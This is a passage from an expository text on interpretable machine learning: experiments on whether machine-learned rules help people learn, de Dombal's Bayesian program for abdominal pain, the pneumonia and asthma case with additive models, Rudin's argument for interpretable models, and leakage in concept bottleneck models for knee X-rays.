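That comparison is important because people learn from examples without help, as Browne and Roycroft both did. The decision tree in Michie's laboratory counted as strong learning because it consisted of explicit tests, but it was not ultra-strong, since it baffled a chess master.

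Muggleton, Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg and their colleagues turned the comparison into a formula. Take two similar groups of people. One briefly studies a set of examples, and the other an explanation of what a program learned from the same examples. Both then put the material away and classify new cases. If *C* is the first group's average accuracy and *C*ₑₓ the second's, the effect of the explanation is

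E = *C*ₑₓ − *C*

This measures *comprehensibility* by what people can do, not by whether a master says a tree looks clear or by how many nodes it has.

In 2018 Muggleton and colleagues reported the first positive result. People who saw the logical rules a program had learned for a classification task did better on new cases than people who saw only the examples. The formula can also give a negative number, which would mean that an explanation made people worse at the task.

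### The Island Game

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) looked for such harm in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. They first tried noughts and crosses with British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and paid volunteers online, and found no consistent effect. The adults already knew the game too well, and the explanations overwhelmed the children.

The researchers disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game by moving the squares around. Nine territories lie on three islands and carry symbols for various resources. A player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. A program learned rules for the first player, using the concept of a *pair*, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

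| Position | Rule, in words | Clauses | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | 1 | No significant difference |
| Win in two | Make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and your opponent none | 2 | Higher scores (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | Make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that after the reply you have no pair but can win in two | 7 | Lower scores (p = 0.005) |

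A clause is a single if-then statement. The seven clauses in the last row include the two for winning in two moves. The results come from the 58 of 90 online volunteers who had middling scores on a preliminary test. Half saw only positions with the correct answers, while the other half also saw the rules, turned into text and pictures. Everyone then chose moves in 15 new positions.

To explain the pattern, Ai and colleagues propose a *cognitive window* with two limits, in the spirit of Michie's human window. The first concerns how hard a rule is to learn. They treat a learner as someone searching through possible sets of rules, and estimate the number of candidates as

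B = *m*ⁿ *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

where *n* is the number of clauses, *m* the number of patterns a clause can follow, *p* the number of concepts available and *j* the most conditions a clause can have. In this game *m* is 4 and *p* and *j* are 2, so each extra clause multiplies the candidates by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two clauses give 1,024 candidates, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. Beyond some limit, people remember only part of the rule and apply the part wrongly. Ai and colleagues put the limit at two clauses for the online volunteers and four for a group of Bamberg students.

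The second limit is that an explanation cannot help if following it takes as much work as solving the problem directly. This fits the case of winning in one move, where the rule amounts to looking for the winning move. The rule for winning in two moves does save work, because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply.

The harm is better established than the benefit. A simple correction for testing three kinds of position multiplies each p-value by three. The corrected p-value is 0.015 for the harm, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but 0.084 for the benefit, above it. The limits of two and four clauses are less certain still. Ai and colleagues inferred them from the participants' written accounts of their moves, then used them to explain scores in the same experiment. The experiment also had only 13 students.

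Nobody in any group gave a good written description of how to win in three. Yet the students had chosen the right move in 20 of the 28 win-in-three positions they tried to describe. Like Michie's experts, they could do more than they could explain, even though they had been playing for less than an hour.

Ai and colleagues also suggest using a player's mistakes to choose what to teach. From one wrong move, a learning program inferred that the player had missed an immediate win because they were trying to stop the opponent from taking an island. A tutor could then address that misunderstanding. This would make the teaching two-way, but they gave only one example.

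### Merging before sorting

If people can absorb only a few clauses at once, a teacher could teach a long rule in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, using *merge sort*, which puts items in order by combining short ordered lists into longer ones until only one list is left. People can therefore learn merging separately, as one part of sorting.

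The volunteers arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. Some learned to merge before practising sorting, and others did the reverse. Within each order, half saw explanations of merging based on rules that a program had learned. The analysis covered only the 79 of 124 recruits whose scores on a reasoning test were near the average, about 20 in each of the four groups.

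Participants who learned merging before sorting did significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations made no significant difference to scores in either task. Ai and colleagues had predicted this for merging, because the learned rule offered no shortcut over working the problem out.

The order effect may instead have arisen because people who practised sorting first had forgotten more by the time they were tested on it. Everyone took the sorting test last, so this group had a lesson on merging in between.

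The study also compared each person's sequence of weighings with known sorting algorithms. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the share of attempts resembling merge sort rose from 2.5 percent in practice to 10 percent in the test. Among those who received explanations, it rose only from 0 to 2.5 percent, while the share resembling quick sort, which splits the items into lighter and heavier groups, rose from 17.5 to 23.8 percent. Ai and colleagues describe this as people rediscovering efficient strategies. If so, the explanations of merging did not particularly encourage people to merge.

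### Explanations that looked better and taught nothing

In all these experiments, people had to help turn the learned rules into readable text, which is slow work. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models for this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. The task in their study was to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to pick the test that comes closest to dividing the possible faults in half.

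Their measure of a good choice is entropy, as in ID3. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, while a test that splits them one and seven yields about 0.54. A program learned the strategy as a set of logical rules. Two language models specialised in code described the rules in English, another model combined the descriptions, and further models graded the results. Researchers then checked the best-rated explanations for errors and chose which to use.

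The 144 people in the analysis learned in one of three ways. Forty had only practice with feedback, 62 also read the machine-written explanations, and 42 read short explanations by an expert. All then chose tests in new circuits, in a system of water pipes with a blockage, and in a search for a number in an ordered list, where the same strategy works. The main analysis, registered in advance, found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

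An exploratory analysis covered the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. Among them, readers of the expert's explanations did clearly better on circuits than the other two groups, and the machine-written explanations still gave no advantage over practice. A single problem is a crude way to identify able learners, so this result needs repeating.

The grading models also compared machine-written explanations with the compact, hand-made ones from the Island Game and sorting studies, and rated the compact ones lower, as lacking context and depth. Judges may therefore rate a longer explanation above a shorter one even when there is no sign that it teaches better. These judges were language models from early 2025. Newer models might write better explanations, but Ai and colleagues trace the problem to the grading criteria, which gave credit for detail and did not penalise an explanation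 for being harder to follow than the task.

This experiment makes ultra-strong learning look harder to achieve than the first success suggested, but it does not overturn the 2018 experiment or the Island Game, because it did not repeat either exactly. The 2018 study found a benefit, and the Island Game found a benefit in one of three kinds of position. Neither later study found that explanations raised average scores.

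### Familiar concepts or short rules?

The results give more evidence about the effect of an explanation's size than about the effect of its vocabulary. All the Island Game rules use ordinary notions such as moves and pairs, but a two-clause rule seems to have helped people while a seven-clause rule confused them, so a shared vocabulary was evidently not enough. In the circuit study, the expert and the language models explained the same learned strategy, and only the expert's shorter explanation showed any sign of helping.

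None of the experiments tested whether the concepts had to be human. In the Island Game, both groups learned what a pair was, so the comparison measured the benefit of the rule, not of the concept. The learning program found the rules without anyone dictating them, which counts against the rules claim, but it built them from a concept that the designers had chosen and given to it.

Guid's "king area" suggests that a concept can be useful even if experts don't already have it. The expert came up with it only when the program showed him a position that his existing advice did not cover. It was useful because he could understand it and a student could aim for it on the board. If someone found a similar idea for Roycroft's phase 4, it would be new to every chess player but might still be easy to teach.

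A direct test would give two groups rules of equal length that took equal effort to apply. One group's rules would use pairs. The other group's would use a category that sorted the positions just as well but that no player would think of, like the zoo's animals of "type B". If both groups improved equally after learning their terms, people would need only short rules, and the machine could supply the vocabulary.

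## Abdominal pain and pneumonia: statistical models in the clinic

Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, built a medical program in the same years as MYCIN but did not try to make it reason like a doctor. It helped diagnose acute abdominal pain, a common emergency with a short list of usual causes. The program contained figures for how often each symptom had occurred in past patients with each disease, and it combined them using a formula from probability theory. Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* reports de Dombal's view that duplicating human thought might be interesting research, but that a program for practical use should make up for human weaknesses, by which he meant doctors' difficulty in handling large amounts of statistical information.

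### Bayes' rule and a sore abdomen

*Bayes' rule* gives the probability of a disease D in a patient with findings s₁ to sₙ. If the findings are independent of one another among patients with the same disease, it takes this form:

P(D | s₁, …, sₙ) ∝ P(D) × P(s₁ | D) × … × P(sₙ | D)

The program works out the right-hand side for each disease, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the program's first trial, 85 patients had appendicitis and 149 had "non-specific" pain, meaning that doctors found nothing that needed surgery. Take only these two possibilities. Suppose, for illustration, that guarding (tensed abdominal muscles) occurs in 60 percent of patients with appendicitis and 20 percent of those with non-specific pain, and that rebound tenderness (pain when the doctor stops pressing) is exactly as common. For a patient with both signs:

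- appendicitis: 85 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 30.6
- non-specific pain: 149 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 6.0

The probability of appendicitis is 30.6 / 36.6, or about 84 percent. Before the examination it was 85 / 234, or 36 percent.

The independence assumption matters here, as it did for MYCIN's certainty factors. If guarding and rebound tenderness always occurred together, the second sign would add no information, and the right answer would be 63 percent.

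De Dombal's group also tried replacing the recorded frequencies with doctors' own estimates, which would have saved collecting thousands of cases. According to Hasman, the program then performed significantly worse. In the soybean project, too, knowledge drawn from past cases worked better than knowledge the expert could state. De Dombal's program did depend on doctors for its vocabulary, but the group refined it. They tested whether different doctors recorded the same finding in the same patient, dropped findings on which doctors disagreed too much, and defined the rest precisely.

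### From one ward in Leeds to eight hospitals

The first trial ran for eleven months in 1971 on a surgical unit at Leeds General Infirmary. It covered 304 patients whose pain had begun within the previous week. Researchers entered into the program what the registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, had recorded on first seeing each patient, and they kept the program's answer from the surgical team. The final diagnosis usually came from an operation.

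| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Admitting doctor | 44.8% |
| House surgeon, the most junior on the team (266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 77.0% |
| Most senior doctor to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the program. The senior doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program's 25 errors also include eight patients with conditions outside its list and two for whom the doctors could not agree on what to enter. The senior doctors wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients with non-specific pain, while the program did so in six. Of the 85 patients who did have appendicitis, the senior doctors missed ten and the program missed one.

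Nobody acted on the program's answers in that trial. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) tested what happened when doctors could see the program's answers. The study involved eight English hospitals, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients, and compared periods before and after the hospitals had the program. By then the program drew on 6,000 past cases from 13 countries and ran on desktop computers.

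| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already perforated at operation | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Serious errors of management | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), but the other changes are too large to be explained that way. Part of the gain in accuracy came from getting doctors to commit to a diagnosis. The study counted a missing diagnosis as a wrong one, and the share of patients whose first doctor gave no diagnosis fell from 14 percent to 2 percent.

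The program was much less accurate than it had been in Leeds. Its first choice was right in 68.2 percent of the cases for which both its answer and the final diagnosis were known. Hasman gives two reasons why such a system is less accurate in a new hospital. Each hospital receives a different mix of patients, which changes the starting probabilities, and doctors in different places use the same medical terms differently.

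### Did doctors want it?

Michie and Johnston wrote in 1984 that doctors were still using one program for acute abdominal pain "only through pressure from higher authority". It could not explain itself, and they thought doctors could not feel confident in such a black box. They did not name the program, so it may not have been de Dombal's. Elsewhere in the book they mention, without complaint, that two Brighton hospitals had asked for a system for the same problem. It was built with de Dombal's help, and the hospitals were using it mainly to train junior surgeons.

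The multi-centre trial partly supports their claim. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey afterwards, 94 percent wanted the system to be more widely available, and only four disapproved of it on principle. But when the trial encouraged doctors to consult the computer, they did so themselves in only 44.5 percent of cases, and a research assistant ran the program for them in another 29.6 percent. Clyma and Lancaster (1993) report in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* that of seven health districts in north-west England that introduced the system in 1987, only two were still using it routinely after twelve months.

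Doctors may have had other reasons for not using it. Nearly a third of those in the survey found it time-consuming when they were busy. Hasman puts a consultation at five minutes, which is too long for someone seeing 15 to 20 patients a day. He adds that doctors rarely feel the need for a second opinion. In a study of fractures, junior doctors were more than 90 percent confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60 percent of the time. MYCIN could explain its conclusions, but it never reached the wards either. Testing Michie's account would require giving one group of doctors the Leeds program with explanations and another group the program without them, and nobody seems to have done this.

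Adding explanations would not have been hard. In the example above, each sign is three times as common in appendicitis as in non-specific pain, so each triples the odds of appendicitis. A program could print this factor beside each finding, and a doctor who doubted that the patient was guarding could remove the factor for that sign.

### The program, the form or the feedback

Hospitals that installed the program also gave doctors a printed form listing what to ask and examine, and some sent them regular reports on their own accuracy. In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups that received different parts of this package. Initial diagnoses were correct in 45.7 percent of cases at baseline, 56.7 percent with forms alone and 64.8 percent with forms and the computer, so on these figures the form improved accuracy slightly more than the computer did. Doctors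 who also received feedback on their performance averaged at least 68 percent at every hospital.

Graham Sutton, the program's most persistent critic, reviewed the evidence and credited much of the benefit to the forms, some to the feedback and none to the computer. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, also said that earlier studies were poorly designed and selectively reported. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, then tested a program of this type on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59 percent of them, an amended version in 56 to 62 percent, and the doctors in 65 percent. He concluded that programs using Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. His figures do not support so broad a conclusion, because a program that is less accurate than a doctor can still help her if it makes different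 mistakes. The original version also did not recognise gynaecological or urological causes.

The evidence on forms alone is not consistent either. Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson (2015) found in *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* that doctors using a structured schedule at a Swedish hospital diagnosed 54 percent of 3,073 patients correctly, compared with 58 percent of 790 patients the year before the schedule was introduced. At some British hospitals, the rates of perforated appendix and unnecessary surgery moved back towards their old levels when the computer was unavailable, even though doctors were still filling in the forms.

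*Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared several kinds of support for doctors in two hospitals, with 12,506 patients. Forms combined with a computer teaching package did at least as well as forms combined with the program's answers on each patient. Doctors therefore seem to have improved through computer teaching, without seeing the program's answers for the patients they were treating. The study does not meet Michie's standard for ultra-strong learning, which requires a comparison with people who have studied only the examples. But it weakens the idea that a computer system can help clinicians only if it works the way they think.

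### Asthma and the risk of dying

In the mid-1990s, a group of American researchers looked for the best way to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The group included Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, who trained neural networks for the project, and Bruce Buchanan, who had worked on MYCIN. The group had the records of about 14,000 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died.

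The standard measure of such predictions is the *AUC*, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the neural network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a single weight and adds up the results.

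Other members of the project had trained a program to learn rules from the same data. One of its rules was that a patient with asthma has a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, which helped them so much that their death rate was lower than the average for pneumonia patients.

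Some invented numbers show why the rule would have been dangerous. Suppose that 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, and that 20 in 100 would die at home. A model trained on the records correctly predicts 5 percent, which is below the average of 11 percent. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it sends these patients home, and their risk becomes 20 percent. The model estimates

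P(death | asthma, usual treatment)

but the decision depends on

P(death | asthma, treatment at home)

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had also received the usual treatment. A model that had learned the asthma pattern would have scored higher on such a test than one that had not.

The neural network had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, but nobody could see it there. The group could have corrected that one pattern, but Caruana worried that the network might contain others that no rule had revealed. The group chose logistic regression for use with patients and gave up the neural network's extra accuracy.

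### Curves that a doctor can read and change

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the data with a *generalised additive model*, a technique that statisticians developed in the 1980s. If *p* is the patient's risk of dying and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the inputs, such as age, temperature and asthma, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each *f* is a curve that a training program fits to the data. De Dombal's calculation for two diseases has the same form when written in logarithms, because multiplying the odds by 3 for each sign becomes adding log 3. But the training program fits all the curves together, so it divides the weight between two signs that usually occur together instead of giving each the full weight.

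Each curve shows how much an input contributes to the risk at each of its values. The curve for age stays low and fairly flat up to about 50, climbs steeply from the mid-sixties to about 90 and then levels off. Logistic regression would have to fit a straight line there. Since the model only adds the contributions, a reader who has looked at all the curves has seen the whole model. Caruana and colleagues also tried a version with a few terms for pairs of inputs, each shown as a coloured map.

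Asthma has only two values, so its graph is two points. If having asthma contributes −0.5, it multiplies the odds of death by *e*^−0.5, or 0.61, which lowers an 11 percent risk to 7 percent. A doctor who sees this can change the contribution to 0, which returns the risk to 11 percent, or to +0.5, which raises it to 17 percent, without changing the rest of the model. Deleting asthma from the data before training would be less safe, because related inputs such as wheezing could take over part of its effect. The right replacement value cannot be estimated from these data, however, because few asthmatic patients went without intensive care. Someone has to choose it from medical knowledge or estimate it in another study.

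In the graphs, heart disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because these patients received care sooner.

This transparency reduced accuracy very little. The table gives AUCs for the pneumonia data and for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

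| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The size of the models is more of a problem. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs, well beyond the seven or so items that Michie and Johnston allowed for short-term memory, and the second task has nearly 4,000. Caruana and colleagues sort the contributions for each patient so that a doctor sees the largest first. That makes a single prediction manageable, but checking the whole model for patterns like the asthma one still means going through the graphs one at a time. The graphs can also vary with the fitting method. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy Are GAMs?* (2021), Chang, Tan and colleagues found that additive models fitted to the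 same data could have noticeably different curves even when their accuracy was similar.

No doctor estimates a patient's risk by adding up 46 numbers, so the additive model doesn't share the structure of expert reasoning any more than de Dombal's program did. People can still inspect and correct it, and it does use doctors' names for its inputs. If the asthma input had been called "feature 17", nobody would have objected to the same graph, because the objection came from what doctors know about asthma and not from anything in the model. The case therefore supports the matching claim for vocabulary, at least where people need to correct a machine, but counts against it for the order and structure of reasoning. It also counts against the rules claim, since a training program produced every curve.

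### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants models of this sort to be the norm wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she criticizes the common practice of training an opaque model and then a second, simpler one to explain it. She argues that if the explanation matched the original model in every case, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which. This is a sharper version of Michie and Johnston's complaint about friendly front ends.

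Rudin also denies that transparent models usually have to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features, many different models tend to predict about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It relies on more than 130 pieces of information and a secret formula. Rudin's group found a list of three rules that used only age, sex and the number of previous offences and was about as accurate on data from Florida.

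She says people should be able to understand the model itself, in a form that suits the field. She does not require handwritten rules or a model that imitates how judges or doctors think.

A few months before Rudin's article appeared, the philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have never required this kind of understanding. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it did. In his view, careful testing serves patients better than a less accurate model that their doctor can follow. The asthma case shows that such testing would have to measure what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions. Drug trials measure what happens to people who take the drug, but the pneumonia models had only predicted what happened to patients under existing care. A trial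 that let the network decide whom to send home might have uncovered the asthma problem, but through the deaths of some asthmatic patients, whereas reading the rules uncovered it at no risk to anyone.

Recent evidence on accuracy mostly favours Rudin for data in tables. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other widely used methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. But in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe a large network, trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, that beat earlier methods, including carefully tuned boosted trees, on tables of up to 10,000 rows. If such networks keep a clear lead, hospitals will have to decide how much accuracy to give up for transparency.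 The difficulty with images is more basic, because a curve showing how the brightness of one pixel affects the risk of disease would mean nothing to a radiologist. This is one reason researchers have trained networks to base their decisions on concepts that doctors use.

### Do transparent models help people decide?

People who can read a model may still use it badly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had about 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The model used either two or eight features. Some people saw only its prediction, while others also saw the weight it gave to each feature.

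People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output but no better at judging when to follow it. When the model badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, those who saw the weights were worse at correcting the error than those who didn't. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them from the apartment's details. Pointing out that the apartment was unusual removed the difference between the groups.

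These were members of the public pricing apartments, and doctors may do better when judging patients. But explanations of an opaque model, the practice Rudin attacks, have not helped doctors much either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, some of whom had pneumonia. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which is not a significant improvement.

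The people who caught the asthma rule were looking for mistakes, and they had time to examine the model before anyone used it. A doctor shown "asthma: −0.5" late in a shift, among 46 contributions to one patient's prediction, might easily overlook it.

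## Knee X-rays: networks made to decide through doctors' concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* is a neural network that must first turn its input, such as an X-ray image, into named findings and then decide from those findings alone. The Covid system whose explanations a radiologist refuted had much the same structure. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave a simple method for turning almost any network into such a model and compared several ways of training it.

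Their medical example was osteoarthritis of the knee. Radiologists grade its severity from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 to 4. They look for a narrowed gap between the bones (*joint-space narrowing*), bony outgrowths (*bone spurs*) and hardened bone near the joint (*sclerosis*). Koh and colleagues had 36,369 X-rays from 4,172 patients, with radiologists' scores for ten findings: narrowing on each side of the knee, and spurs and sclerosis at four sites each. They merged the two lowest Kellgren–Lawrence grades, so their scale runs from 0 to 3.

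### Two functions, trained in three ways

The model consists of two functions, one after the other:

- ĉ = *g*(*x*) turns the image *x* into ten numbers, one for each finding.
- ŷ = *f*(ĉ) turns the ten numbers into a grade.

Training requires both the findings *c* and the grade *y* that radiologists recorded for each X-ray. Koh and colleagues tried three methods:

- **Independent.** *g* learns to predict the radiologists' findings from the images, while *f* learns to predict grades from the radiologists' findings. Only when the model is in use does *f* receive *g*'s estimates.
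- **Sequential.** *g* learns first, in the same way. *f* then learns from *g*'s estimates, errors included.
- **Joint.** Both learn at once, by minimising (error in the grade) + λ × (error in the findings). If λ is small, training can distort the findings wherever that improves the grade.

They also tried the method on photographs of 200 bird species, where the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee column gives the root mean square error, roughly the typical size of a mistake, in grades.

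| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Networks that decided through doctors' concepts graded knee X-rays no less accurately than the ordinary network, and the sequential model matched it after training on only about a quarter of the X-rays. The task suits the method unusually well, though, because doctors define the grade by the findings used as concepts. Using concepts reduced accuracy somewhat on the bird task.

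Researchers can also train an ordinary network first and then search it for concept vectors, which are directions in its internal numbers that correspond to properties of the input. Koh and colleagues tried this and recovered the findings less accurately than the bottleneck models did, with an error of 0.68 compared with 0.53.

### A doctor changes one finding

Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two findings, each scored from 0 to 3, and that *f* is

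grade = 0.8 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs

For some X-ray, *g* estimates narrowing at 1 and spurs at 2, so the grade is 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8, close to 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. She sets spurs to 0, and *f* now gives 0.8, close to 1, without any retraining. A decision that she can correct in this way is very near the refutable decision that Michie and Johnston asked for.

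Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's estimates with the radiologists' recorded scores. Correcting two findings per X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model benefited most when they corrected all ten, as one would expect, since its *f* had learned from radiologists' scores. But no doctor took part, and a doctor in a clinic would not always choose the right finding to correct or give it the recorded score.

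In a joint model with λ set at 0.01, replacing the estimates with the true findings made the grades slightly less accurate. The model's *f* had evidently learned to use the ten numbers as something other than the findings they were labelled as.

### What else a score can carry

A radiologist scores a spur as 1 or 2. The network's estimate may be 1.93 or 2.07, and *f* is free to make use of the difference. *Leakage* is the name for information in a concept score that the concept itself does not contain. In symbols, a score ĉᵢ leaks information about the grade if

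I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

where I(a; b), the *mutual information*, measures how much knowing a reduces one's uncertainty about b.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in the knee data by training models with only one finding in the bottleneck. One finding should predict the grade poorly. The errors below are averages over the ten findings.

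| Where the single score comes from | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|
| Radiologist | 0.69 |
| Independent model | 0.68 |
| Sequential model | 0.64 |
| Joint model | 0.47 |

The joint model with all ten findings had an error of 0.42. A single number, nominally a measure of one finding such as sclerosis at one site, therefore carried nearly all the information used to grade the knee. Anyone who read it as a measure of sclerosis would be badly misled.

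Margeloiu and colleagues thought independent training might be the only method that gave the concepts their intended role. But even when the networks are trained separately, the concept scores can carry extra information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that included neither. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using those two estimates. Since the true answer to both questions was always "no", the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time. The score for "is a 4" depends on how much a digit resembles a 4, and a later network can use the differences in resemblance between digits.

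*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that ordinary testing misses leakage because leakage does not lower accuracy. One remedy is to round each estimate to yes or no before *f* receives it, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls an ad hoc bottleneck. But Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that enough yes-or-no concepts, even meaningless ones, carry a good deal of information about an image.

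Newer tests measure leakage directly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained models after shuffling the concept labels among the images. A model that still predicts well after this must be using information other than the concepts. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one, but "label-free" models, which get their concepts from language models instead of human annotators, leaked strongly. A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model relies on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with almost no leakage predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

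### Tail colour without the tail

A score can also agree with the experts' labels for the wrong reason. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of bird photographs and measured how much each concept score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering the part that a concept described changed its score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. In one example, covering the tail did not change the estimate of its colour, which the researchers attributed to the network inferring tail colour from the body or head. Margeloiu and colleagues had also found earlier that a map of the pixels influencing the "wing pattern" score covered the whole bird, though they cautioned that such maps may not suit these models.

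The usual labels for these photographs encourage this. Each original label came from one member of the public, not a bird expert. Because the labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote and gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A network that recognises the species and supplies its usual tail colour is therefore marked correct. A birdwatcher might also infer the colour of a hidden tail from the species, but she would know that she had not seen it.

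Raman and colleagues prove that when concepts are strongly correlated, a predictor can predict one accurately from the others alone. Training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced the problem. Nobody ran the masking test on the knees, but spurs and narrowing both become more common as arthritis advances, so a "spur" score might well depend partly on the gap between the bones. The score would then be wrong mainly for unusual patients, whose X-rays a doctor most needs to check.

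Using concepts did protect the models somewhat against irrelevant cues. When Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, the ordinary network misidentified 63 percent of them, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50 percent.

### When the list is too short

Mahinpei and colleagues also built an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the answer is "yes" if at least two of them hold. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can be sure of the answer when those two agree, and otherwise has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. That gives an AUC of 0.875. A joint model with only those two concepts in its bottleneck reached an AUC of 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have contained information about the third.

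Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from such results in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. He argues that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete outside the laboratory, and that a model using only those concepts will be too inaccurate for anyone to want. A model trained to avoid leakage identified 48 percent of birds correctly from only 22 concepts, while a model with 500 extra, unnamed units alongside those concepts identified 73 percent.

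He calls leakage *benign* if the extra information covers what the concepts miss and stays separate from the part of the model that a user overwrites. To encourage this, he penalizes the model during training for mistakes it makes after all its concepts have been set to their true values. With this penalty, the model with 500 extra units responded well to corrections and relied on much the same concepts as the leak-free model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, compared with 4.5 for two leak-free models trained from different starting points.

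This is good evidence that a model can leak and still be correctable. The defence is less convincing for people who want to know why the model reached its verdict. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions. But a leak-free model's verdict depends only on the listed concepts, so they do explain it, even if it is more often wrong. If the model also uses 500 unnamed units, a doctor could agree with every finding it lists and still not know how it reached the grade.

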